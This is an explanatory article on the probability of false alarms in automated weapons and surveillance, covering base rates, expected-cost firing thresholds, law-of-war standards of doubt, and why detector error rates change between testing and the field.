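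The reply is correct but incomplete. Headlines about thousands of innocent Pakistanis marked for death went beyond the evidence. But the NSA declined to explain how it used the results, and its former director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", referring to call and location records in general. Human review also has limits. According to the slides in The Intercept's *GHOSTMACHINE*, which describe another NSA tool for sorting leads, analysts often still have "too many identifiers" of possible interest after their first checks. One person would need about 370 hours to review 4,400 alarms at 12 an hour, the pace Erbacher assumes for cybersecurity analysts.

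### More criteria, more coincidences

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows why requiring more evidence before raising an alarm, such as fifteen suspicious matches instead of one, can fail as a remedy for false alarms.

A hypothetical system checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as visits to certain places or calls to certain numbers. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, false alarms become much more likely. An innocent person matches five on average and has a 0.0226% chance of reaching 15, so the system would flag about 226 people in a city of one million innocent people.

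Collecting more data without raising the threshold produces many more false alarms. With 2,000 attributes, the average innocent person matches ten, and the same threshold of 15 flags about 83,000 people in the city.

Those figures assume that matches are independent, but in practice they come in bundles. Someone who lives beside a suspect market will visit it, shop near it and call people who work there. If the 1,000 attributes came in 200 bundles of five that always matched together, three bundles matching by chance would be enough to reach 15 matches, and the system would flag about 80,000 innocent people. An analyst who sees 15 matches may therefore have only three independent ones. Pollanen describes this as a fall in the effective number of attributes.

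### Ten decisions a second

A gun that makes a new decision on every camera frame accumulates decisions much faster than a phone-records program that might score each person once a month. Computer networks have had the same problem for decades. Erbacher considered a network that receives about 120 million packets of data an hour and a detector that raises a false alarm on 0.37% of them. That detector would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

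If each decision has a probability q of causing a false alarm, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n decisions is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

A gun whose detector processes ten frames a second checks 864,000 frames a day. Even if only one frame in a million raises a false alarm, the formula gives a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a day and a 99.8% chance in a week.

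Frames are not independent, though, because two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. Whatever fooled the software in one will probably fool it in the next. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a demonstration video in which software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. The software could keep marking the tree as a target for as long as the light and camera angle stayed the same.

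Suppose that every error lasts 30 seconds, or 300 frames, while the average remains one false frame in a million. Errors would then begin about once a year instead of almost once a day. The chance of one starting on a given day would be about 0.3%, so the formula's 58% is too high for a gun like this. But each error would produce 300 false frames in a row. A rule that the gun may fire only after ten matching frames works well against a momentary flicker, but it would offer no protection against an error this long, such as one caused by a tree.

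A per-frame error rate therefore doesn't measure how many separate harmless objects the gun will mistake for targets in a day, which is what a commander most needs to know. An error rate per object would be better. If 200 birds a day fly past a turret and its software misclassifies one bird in 1,000, the chance of at least one false target that day is 18%. Across the twelve turrets that Zelensky announced, it would be 91%. These bird numbers are invented, since Ukraine has published no such rates. The calculation also assumes that errors on different birds are independent, which is not fully true. Birds arrive in flocks, and twelve turrets running the same software would tend to make the same mistake about the same unusual species.

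### Where real threats are less rare

The same arithmetic shows where automatic detection can work well. In the next table, only the base rate changes. The detector is the one from the city example, with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate.

| Share of real threats among everything examined | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
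| 1 in 2 | 99% |

Automatic weapons have mostly operated in the conditions near the bottom of this table because, as Sari notes, armies have used them mainly against missiles and military aircraft. An armed force can create similar conditions on land by closing and fencing an area and warning people to stay out, so that a larger share of those who enter are hostile.

Closing a zone means fewer harmless people enter it, but the detector is just as likely to flag a lost hiker inside the fence as one outside it. The base rate can also change while the software stays the same. If attackers stop coming and farmers return to their fields, every alarm is false and precision falls to zero. Someone therefore has to keep checking who is in the zone.

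An earlier filter, such as the radar that cues Sky Sentinel's camera, can raise the base rate without a fence. Suppose that in the city of one million, a first detector flags 95 of the 100 attackers and 1% of the harmless people, or 9,999. A second detector with the original error rates then examines only the people the first one flagged. It flags 94 attackers and 100 harmless people, so precision rises from 1% to 48%.

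A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also flagged all 9,999 harmless people whom the first had flagged, precision would still be about 1%. If it wrongly flagged 30% of them, precision would be 3%. Radar and a camera measure different things, which is a good reason to combine them. Omnilert's staff reviewed the same image as the software and made the same mistake of identifying a gun.

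In early experiments, SKYNET's first detector had an equal error rate of 10% to 20%, which means that at one threshold it missed that share of couriers and wrongly flagged the same share of other people. When the designers restricted the comparison to phones seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, the results were "much worse", according to the NSA slides. The restriction had removed many of the people who were easiest to tell apart from couriers.

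## How certain a weapon should be before it fires

A weapon fires when a person's threat score passes a threshold. If its designers raise that threshold, a larger share of its alarms will be correct and it will kill fewer harmless people, but more attackers will get through. No threshold prevents both errors unless every attacker scores higher than every harmless person, and rifles or phone records do not separate the two groups that cleanly.

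Suppose that 100,000 people, 100 of them attackers, pass a sentry gun whose software scores each person from 0 to 100. Suppose also that each missed attacker counts as one unit of harm and each harmless person shot counts as ten.

| Score needed to fire | Attackers missed | Harmless people shot | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun switched off | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 95 | 40 | 1 | 50 |
| 90 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
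| 80 | 10 | 9 | 100 |
| 60 | 2 | 100 | 1,002 |

A threshold of 90 does the least harm overall. Lowering it to 80 would stop ten more attackers but kill seven more harmless people, making the gun no better than leaving it off. The best setting also depends on how much a harmless person's death counts relative to a missed attacker. Leaving the gun off would be best if the death counted 100 times as much, and a threshold of 80 would be best if the two counted equally.

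### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that a target is hostile, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss. Firing is a mistake only if the target is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding fire is a mistake only if the target is hostile, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Firing is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

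*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for decisions such as whether a bank should approve a card payment. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a false positive and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false positive is 10 times as bad as a miss, it is about 91%, and at 100 times it is about 99%. If a miss is worse, the threshold falls below 50%. Elkan notes that a bank may sensibly refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost it far more than an annoyed customer.

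Whoever uses the formula has to choose the costs. A commander who counted only his own side's losses would enter a very small C_FP and get a very low threshold. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines, which is easy to do by accident. For example, someone who counts a farmer's death as a cost of firing and his survival as a separate benefit of holding fire has counted the farmer's life twice.

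### What the rule requires of a detector

A supplier usually describes a detector by its error rates, so it helps to restate the rule in those terms. Bayes' rule turns the condition on p into a limit on the false positive rate:

false positive rate < (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(1 − base rate) × (C_FP ÷ C_FN)]

With one attacker per 1,000 people and a detection rate of 90%, the false alarm rate can be at most about 0.009% if firing on a harmless person is judged 10 times as bad as missing an attacker. That is nine of the 99,900 harmless people in the table. If it is judged 100 times as bad, the limit falls to 0.0009%, or less than one person. To show with 95% confidence that a detector met even the looser limit, testers would need about 33,000 harmless people to pass it without a false alarm.

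The NSA team's best false alarm rate for SKYNET, 0.008%, would be too high if only 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers and the software caught half of them. The limit at 10 to 1 would then be about 880 times lower than that rate.

A detector can meet the limit and still fire too readily, because the limit applies to all its alarms together, while the rule for p applies to each shot. When the threshold is 80, the gun shoots 99 people, of whom 90 (91%) are attackers. With a threshold of 90, it would not shoot 17 of those people, and only ten of the 17 (59%) are attackers.

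### A ship and an incoming missile

The same calculation gives a very different answer for a warship's gun. An object 6 km away and approaching at 300 metres per second will arrive in 20 seconds. Few harmless things fly like that, there are usually few bystanders, and one missile that gets through may sink the ship.

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, the threshold for firing is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If one such object in 100 is a missile, a detector that catches 99% of missiles can meet that threshold while wrongly flagging up to 10% of the harmless objects, about 1,100 times the rate allowed for the sentry gun. If one in ten is a missile, the starting probability is above 9%, so even without a classifier the ship would do better to shoot at all of them than at none.

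This holds only when hitting a harmless object would do little harm. If the object could be either an airliner with 300 people aboard or a missile that would kill all 200 of the ship's crew, and every life counts equally, the weapon should fire only when the probability that the object is a missile is above 60%.

An objection to one of these guns may therefore not hold for the other. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make this point about military AI in general in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They want critics and regulators to name the particular system and the risks of using it.

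### When a score is a probability

The rule requires a probability, but a classifier's score may not be one. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 95% of the cases it scores at 0.95 are hostile. To check this, engineers need reliable records of which past cases were hostile. They group those cases by score and count the hostile ones in each group.

Software can rank cases well and still give badly wrong probabilities. Elkan describes a common type of classifier that tends to rank cases correctly but gives most of them scores too close to 0 or 1. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from medical screening, where a missed case counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, so patients should be flagged when their chance of disease is above one third. An overconfident model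 scores patients with a 40% chance at 23% and fails to flag them. The same distortion turns a true 70% into 93%, so a weapon with a threshold of 91% would fire at people who had a 30% chance of being harmless.

A change in the base rate can also make a correct score wrong. Suppose engineers calibrate a classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and a score of 0.95 is accurate for that group. In a valley where one person in 1,000 is a fighter, someone with the same measurements has only a 1.9% probability of being one. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the score, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that users of a calibrated classifier know how to move the threshold when the base rate or the severity of each kind of error changes. But they have to know the new base rate, and armies rarely know what share of the people in a valley are fighters.

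Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested such thresholds on software that chooses between written options and attaches a probability to its choice. Brom wanted the software to be right 95% of the time when that probability was above the threshold. For one model, a threshold set on English text achieved this in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Across 190 evaluations of both models studied, thresholds based only on the accuracy observed in a sample missed their target in 147. A method that adds a margin for sampling error met the target in all 190, though it too failed in some tests on new text. A weapon's engineers also have to set its threshold on a limited sample, but these figures don't carry over to weapons, which process other kinds of data.

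Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. If one person in 1,000 is an attacker, a classifier that gave everybody a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish attackers from anyone else. Engineers often summarise calibration as one average, the expected calibration error. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows that improving this average does not guarantee better decisions. For a sentry gun, the average would mostly reflect the thousands of harmless people with scores near zero, but the gun fires only on the few people with scores near the top.

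### Why a shot differs from other alarms

Nobody can undo a shot, whereas a bank can release a payment it wrongly blocked, and police could take the handcuffs off Taki Allen. Any estimate of the harm from a false positive therefore has to include everything the victim loses.

Most alarms also lead to a check before anyone takes drastic action. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) adds this option to the cost rule, for a medical system that can send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. Suppose a false positive costs 10, a miss costs 1, and a review costs 0.1 and is always right. Acting without a review is then best only when (1 − p) × 10 is less than 0.1, so p must be above 99%, compared with 91% when no review is possible. An armed force that can easily check should therefore demand more certainty before it fires without checking. A drone crew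 watching a parked car can often wait, but a turret with 4.5 seconds to stop a jet drone has to act on the data it already has.

Firing can also hurt bystanders when the label is correct, as falling wreckage does in Kyiv. If B is the expected harm to bystanders from each shot, the threshold becomes

p > (C_FP + B) ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

With a false-positive cost of 10, a false-negative cost of 1 and bystander harm of 0.5, the threshold rises from 91% to 95%. If bystander harm (B) is greater than the false-negative cost (C_FN), the threshold is above 100%, so even certainty about the target would not justify the shot. A separate legal rule, proportionality, covers this harm. It forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

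### The legal duties to verify and to respect doubt

The main legal rules on mistaken identity are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty known as Additional Protocol I. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires attackers to treat that person as one. The United States has not joined the treaty, but many lawyers consider both rules binding on every state as customary law.

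The legal scholar Adil Haque discusses a failure to verify a target in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*. In September 2015 the American-led coalition bombed the Razzo family's homes in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four people. Drones had recorded 95 minutes of footage over three days, which showed unarmed men opening a gate for cars. The coalition interpreted this as "access control" at an Islamic State site. Haque argues that the evidence was equally consistent with a family home (in statistical terms, a likelihood ratio of about 1), and that attackers have to look for evidence that is inconsistent with the target being civilian.

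The duty to verify targets falls on people. When a weapon picks its own targets, nobody can verify the particular person it will shoot, so the people in charge have to test the threat pattern and find out who else in the area might fit it before they switch the weapon on. Much of the dispute over such weapons is about whether these checks can ever satisfy Article 57 where civilians are present.

States also disagree about how much doubt rules out an attack. The Netherlands gives a person the benefit of any doubt. Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt", and adds that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Norway's military manual weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan surveyed these positions in *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Articles of War, 2025). They found general agreement that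 a rule exists and that attackers need not be absolutely convinced, but little agreement beyond that.

Until 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual said that no such presumption existed. It now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Nasu and Watts, who teach law at the US Military Academy, criticised this change in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). They argue that the treaty's rule applies only when there is doubt, whereas the manual has soldiers start by assuming that everything around them is civilian. They ask whether this will cause dangerous hesitation. They also cite the lawyer Bill Boothby's view that, for forces defending themselves against a surprise attack, an object's dubious character may be enough to justify attacking it. That would help the ship's crew much more than the operators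 of a sentry gun beside a village.

### Whether the standard can be a number

American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had to have "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. For strikes on suspected terrorists outside war zones, President Obama's 2013 policy required "near certainty" about the target and "near certainty" that no civilians would be hurt.

President Trump's first-term rules reportedly kept "near certainty" for the safety of civilians but lowered the standard for the target's presence to "reasonable certainty", according to Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*. Common Dreams (2021), citing The New York Times, reported that exceptions often lowered the standard for civilians too, but only for adult men. President Biden's 2022 policy again required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed (Kokotakis, 2023). Trump rescinded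 it on January 30, 2025 and brought back the earlier rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026).

None of these phrases comes with a percentage. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, two military law specialists, get close to one. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, propose that an attack on an uncertain target is lawful when

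value of the military effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

The chance that the weapon kills whoever it hits appears on both sides of the inequality and usually cancels out. If killing the target would certainly produce the military effect, the condition reduces to p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, the expected-cost rule. The paper's version also covers cases where the effect is less certain. For example, if a deputy might replace a dead commander, making it half as valuable to kill him, a threshold of 91% rises to 95%.

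Schmitt and Schauss nevertheless refuse to put numbers into their formula. They say that nobody can express the value of an attack mathematically or calculate its chances precisely. They also say that a fixed threshold would misrepresent how armies work, because a valuable target justifies accepting more doubt than a minor one. They offer the formula only as a way for a reasonable commander to think.

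Schmitt and Schauss describe how Geoffrey Corn, another legal scholar, borrows graded standards from American law on police searches. He would require only "reasonable suspicion" for enemy soldiers and military equipment, "probable cause" for objects that civilians normally use, and a "preponderance" of the evidence for civilians who join the fighting. For unconventional targets away from active fighting, he suggests something like "clear and convincing" proof. Only preponderance has a commonly accepted number, above 50%.

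The best argument for stating the required certainty as a number is that it exposes the trade-off. Someone who accepts 80% certainty as enough to fire is treating a wrongly killed civilian as four times as bad as a missed fighter, and others can then question that ratio. The risk is false precision, since a stated 80% is only as accurate as the calibration and the base rate behind it.

A weapon that fires on its own needs a certainty threshold in its software. If the law doesn't set one, an engineer or a commander will. The software could use different thresholds in different places, but people would still have to set them before seeing the situation.

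### Killing someone who is probably a civilian

The cost rule can allow soldiers to shoot someone who is probably a civilian, which many people find unacceptable. Suppose that soldiers see a person who may be about to kill ten of them. If all lives count equally, a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, so the threshold for firing is 9%. The rule then allows the soldiers to shoot even if the person is 90% likely to be a civilian.

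Haque (2012) argues in *Killing in the Fog of War* that simply balancing military against humanitarian harms ignores a moral difference, since killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death. He proposes that soldiers may not attack unless they reasonably believe that the target is a combatant, a minimum he later described as a clear preponderance of reliable evidence. Above that minimum, the certainty required varies with the consequences of error, with extra weight against killing.

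An engineer could express part of this by raising C_FP. The minimum needs a separate line of code, because it has to hold however large C_FN becomes:

threshold = the higher of the minimum and C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Even this leaves out Haque's requirement that the evidence be reliable enough to support a belief. A high score from a classifier trained on seven couriers might exceed the threshold and still be too unreliable to meet that requirement.

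Haque also requires soldiers to accept whatever risk is needed to reach the required certainty, and to hold their fire if they can't or won't accept it.

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2015) argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, at the time, that the person was innocent. This is another reason not to treat C_FP as fixed, since it would rise as p falls. If the threshold were lowered from 95% to 60%, the weapon would kill more innocent people, and on Lazar's view each added death would be a worse wrong than a death at 95%.

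Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque brings in ideas from outside the law. They argue that states have accepted a law that balances military necessity against humanity, and that the amount of tolerable doubt should follow from that balance. Their reply is strong as an account of current law, but they don't answer Haque's claim that the balance can permit killing people who are probably civilians.

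Kimberly Ferzan's reply in *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) is closer to Haque's own position. She keeps a minimum but bases it on the preponderance of the evidence instead of the soldier's belief, partly because relying on beliefs causes practical problems. Her version is easier to apply to a machine, which has evidence but arguably no beliefs. She rejects the extra weight against killing above the minimum. She argues that adding it counts the same consideration twice, and that even if it didn't, the extra weight should be small because soldiers have special duties to protect one another.

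That last argument is much weaker for an unattended gun. A soldier who waits for a better look at an approaching stranger may be killed, and so may his comrades. If a sentry robot waits with nobody nearby, the army risks losing a robot. The main danger of not firing on an intruder is then what he could do further on, where guards may still have time to stop him.

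## Why error rates change between the test range and the field

Engineers need a detector's error rates to set its threshold, and they measure those rates in tests. A reported accuracy figure applies to one version of the software and one set of cases, recorded in particular places with particular sensors. It is a good estimate of accuracy in the field only if the test was large enough, conditions in the field resemble those in the test and nobody is trying to fool the software. Once the weapon is in use, someone also has to find out which shots were mistakes, or the army won't know when the figure is out of date.

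### Rare errors need large tests

A gun that never picked out a harmless person during testing may still do so in use. If p is the chance of a false positive in each trial, the chance that n independent trials produce none is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give such a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, explains this "rule of three" with the example of a proofreader who has found no typos so far. By this rule, 300 trials without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. The same formula gave the figure of 33,000 harmless people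 needed to test the sentry gun. Even at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the twelve turrets in the earlier bird example would pick out a false target about every four days.

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of showing no errors. Doctors face the same problem with new operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* warns them that a complication not seen in a series of patients can still happen to the next one.

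The trials also have to be independent, and successive video frames are not. Wood and colleagues describe a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, that can lock onto fixed targets without an operator in an emergency. Its software was trained on more than 800,000 frames. If those were consecutive frames recorded at 30 a second, they would amount to about seven and a half hours of video. A test on 30,000 such frames would be equivalent to far fewer than 30,000 independent trials.

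Armies can collect some harmless cases easily. For example, they could leave a disarmed gun beside a busy road for a month and record each time it would have fired. Recording thousands of fighters surrendering would be much harder. The error rate measured at the road would also apply only to that road in that month's weather.

### New backgrounds, weather and camouflage

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how developers commonly split one collection of data at random, train the software on one part and test it on the other. The test cases then come from the same places, days and sensors as the training cases. Software that scores well can handle similar cases, but it may be relying on features of the data that will be absent elsewhere.

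Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested whether a neural network could identify vehicles in radar images from the surrounding ground alone. On MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for more than 25 years, a modern network identified the vehicle 99.1% of the time. When Shaya blanked out the centre of each image in both training and testing, leaving only a thin frame of ground, the network was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground around each vehicle was similar in the training and test images, so the network could learn to recognise the ground.

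Shaya then used ATRNet-STAR, a newer set covering 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, scored 96.8% on other images from those scenes but only 22.8% on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background raised accuracy on the unfamiliar scenes to 30.8%, so the background caused some of the errors, but most of the loss remained. Accuracy also fell as the radar's viewing angle moved further from the nearest one used in training, averaging 57% at a difference of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

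Every image in the test contained a vehicle, and the network only had to name its type, so these rates don't measure how often a weapon would attack harmless objects. But a weapon sent to destroy one type of truck would have to make the same kind of choice, and a wrong answer could lead it to target a bus.

Recordings from the Ukrainian front show how false alarms can increase. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) tested software that detects small drones by sound, including an existing model from the Ukrainian company Zvook. They used winter recordings from combat zones and field tests, and spring recordings only from combat zones, in places new to the software.

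| Zvook's existing model | Winter | Spring |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drones detected | 93.7% | 59.9% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 81.6% |
| F1, a score that combines the two | 96.4% | 69.1% |

Small drones made up between 4% and 5% of the recordings in both seasons, so a change in the base rate doesn't explain the fall in precision. The paper's figures imply that the false positive rate rose about twentyfold, from 0.03% in winter (about six false alarms among 17,800 other recordings) to 0.7% in spring (about 340 among 52,200). The team's analysis suggests that the drones sounded much the same in both seasons and that the background noise had changed, so tests on more drones would not have revealed the problem.

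Bad weather can stop a weapon from firing at a real threat because its detector misses the target. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten levels of artificial fog to clear video of drones. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or makes false detections. The score dropped from 0.956 in clear air to 0.048 in the thickest fog, mostly because the detector missed more of the drones. At the third-lightest fog level, it found only 38% of them, compared with 92% in clear air. A test using only clear air and thick fog would not have shown that light fog was enough to make the detector unreliable.

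Camouflage changes how a target looks and can make a detector less accurate. Researchers at the Dutch defence institute TNO and Radboud University trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. Its mean average precision was 86.6 out of 100 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*). Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was still easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another.

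*SULAND v2* (2026) compared software for spotting landmines from drones and ground vehicles, and every detector did worse in unfamiliar conditions. The most robust detector's score fell only from 0.880 to 0.799, while most of the others that did well in familiar conditions lost considerably more. An army that chose a detector only by its score in familiar conditions could easily pick one with a much larger drop.

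Conditions in a war also keep changing after testing ends. Colijn and Podar give the example of new uniforms, which could make a detector worse at recognising combatants even if its software stays the same.

### Opponents who look for errors

Unlike fog, an enemy can target a detector's weak points. A test that finds one error in 10,000 cases measures how often error-causing cases turn up by chance. An opponent who discovers what fools the software can repeat it every day, and the error rate on those cases may be close to 100%. The 3/n bound does not apply here because it holds only when field cases are drawn in the same way as test cases.

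*Known Unknowns*, a UN Institute for Disarmament Research report on data problems, warns that hostile forces can manipulate the data a weapon collects. In one civilian example, researchers tricked a car's driving software into misreading a speed limit and accelerating.

An opponent may try to cause either kind of error, by hiding a real threat or by making something harmless look hostile. The second wastes ammunition and could lead the gun's owner to kill civilians. Hiding can also endanger civilians. If fighters start to dress and travel like farmers, engineers may widen the threat pattern to catch them again, and more real farmers will then fit it.

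An army can hire people to attack the army's detectors before an enemy does. This is worth doing because engineers can try to fix each weakness the attackers find. But it can't show what the error rate will be in the field, since an enemy may think of something the hired attackers did not.

### Mistakes that nobody records

Soldiers can watch for errors that testing has revealed, such as a camera mislabeling trees as people. Popular Science gives the example of an infrared sensor that registers the heat of several radiators as a group of people. If this never happened in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

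Even in the field, an army may not learn about some of the weapon's errors. A missed drone usually blows something up, so the army finds out. But if the gun shoots a harmless person, the body may lie in territory the army doesn't hold, or the army may count the person as an attacker. American officials described a counting method of that kind in 2012.

This imbalance can push a threshold in the wrong direction. The next table returns to the sentry gun example, in which each missed attacker has a weight of one and each harmless person shot has a weight of ten. It shows what happens if the army learns of every missed attacker but recognises only one in ten deaths of harmless people as a mistake.

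| Score needed to fire | Attackers missed | Harmless people shot | True cost | Cost in the army's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 40 | 1 | 50 | 41 |
| 90 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 22 |
| 80 | 10 | 9 | 100 | 19 |
| 60 | 2 | 100 | 1,002 | 102 |

A conscientious commander who relied on the records would lower the threshold from 90 to 80. The gun would then kill seven more harmless people, although its performance would look better in the records.

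The records can also make the next version of the software worse. At a threshold of 80, the gun shoots 90 attackers and nine harmless people. If the army records eight of the nine as attackers, the gun's precision appears to be 99% when it is 91%. A new classifier trained on those records will tend to give higher scores to people like those eight. If the army shoots such people and records them the same way, the version after that will be worse again.

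Engineers have ways to train software on data that contain some wrong labels. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) tests one on the MSTAR images. Researchers know which vehicle each image shows, so they can check whether the method worked. After a strike there may be no correct label to check against. The wrong labels would also not be random, since they would all belong to people whom the software had already misjudged.

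Some software could keep learning while in service. Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, a thesis on autonomous weapons and international law, notes that programmers might not know what data such a system had learned from or how it had changed. Lawyers have asked whether a weapon that modifies itself needs a new legal review. Its test results raise a similar problem, because they come from an earlier version of the software.

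### The same mistake in every gun

Two guns running the same software will classify the same image the same way, whereas two soldiers looking at the same stranger may disagree because one has better eyesight or has seen someone like him before.

Suppose a new model of delivery drone flies past 100 guard posts. If each post has a soldier with an independent 1% chance of mistaking it for an attack drone, the expected number of mistaken shots is one, and the chance of more than five is below one in 1,000. Now suppose every post has the same software, and there is a 1% chance that this software will misclassify the new model. The expected number of mistaken shots is still one, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 100.

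The average error rate is the same in both cases, so a commander can't use it to predict the second. A commander might reasonably prefer the soldiers, because a force can investigate one bad shot and warn the other posts, whereas 100 bad shots in an afternoon could destroy a friendly unit's drones or start a fight with a neighbouring country.

Using several versions of the software may not reduce these errors much. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained their clear-weather detector three times from different random starting points, and all three failed almost completely in the thickest fog. Shaya compared a network first trained on photographs with one first trained on about 180,000 radar images. Both could identify many MSTAR vehicles from the background alone, and the radar-trained one did so more often (79.2% against 73.3%). Neither paper shows that the different versions failed on the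 same images, but the results suggest that an army would gain little by buying from two suppliers if both had trained their software on the same data.

Identical software is an extreme case of a problem that armies already have. Soldiers share training, orders and rumours, so their mistakes aren't fully independent either. In Kabul, for example, the warning about a white Corolla influenced everyone watching Zemari Ahmadi's car.

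### Correcting every gun at once

The main reply to these worries is that the guns run identical software, so engineers can correct all of them at once. They can replay the exact image that caused a mistaken shot, change the software, test it again and send out the new version. Soldiers have to learn the lesson one by one and may forget it.

Retraining often works. Stein and colleagues used an AI image editor to add camouflage to photographs of bare vehicles. When these made up a quarter of the training images, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the drop caused by camouflage, with no loss on bare vehicles. On the Ukrainian spring recordings, Vilhurin and colleagues used a pair of new models to raise F1 from the existing model's 69.1% to 82.2%, and precision rose to 92.7%.

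Correcting a detector's errors in one condition can also cause new errors in another. When Levy Birkental and colleagues trained their detector on foggy images as well as clear ones, its mean average precision in moderate fog rose from 0.229 to 0.829, but in clear air the share of its detections that were false rose from about 3% to about 5%.

Adding training images for only some types of vehicle can make a network worse at identifying the others. Shaya trained a network without any images from a new viewing angle, 45 degrees from the nearest familiar one, and it identified 22.4% of vehicles correctly from that angle. Shaya then added images from the new angle for most types of vehicle but left out a few. Accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, because the network assigned most of them to the types whose images had been added. An army that updated its guns with pictures of a new enemy truck,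 but had no matching pictures of local buses, could make the guns more likely to fire on buses.

The reply therefore holds when someone recognises that the shot was a mistake and engineers have correctly labelled examples of similar cases, both hostile and harmless. The new version also has to pass the old tests as well as the new one, and it needs its own 30,000 trials without an error to support a claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000. The army has to be able to switch the guns off or update them before they meet the same case again. A turret guarding a power station in friendly territory could meet all these conditions. A drone that picks its own targets after losing its radio link can't receive a correction, and people near its targets may have no safe way to report a mistake.

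Engineers who monitor the incoming data may be able to act before the first mistaken shot. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) studies tools that raise an alarm when a drone's images stop resembling its training data, including how quickly they do so. Such an alarm doesn't require anyone to examine the dead. It might have helped with the Ukrainian recordings, since the background noise from the two seasons was easy to tell apart. But an alarm would show only that conditions had changed, and a commander would still have to decide whether to stop using the gun.

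Faults are also easier to trace in hand-written software than in learned software. Older weapons such as the Patriot follow rules that people wrote, so engineers can work out why an input led to a particular output, according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). Being able to trace faults did not prevent fatal accidents, but it helped investigators explain them. Engineers can retrain learned software until a known mistake disappears, but they may not know which similar mistakes remain.

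### Whether deep learning should identify targets

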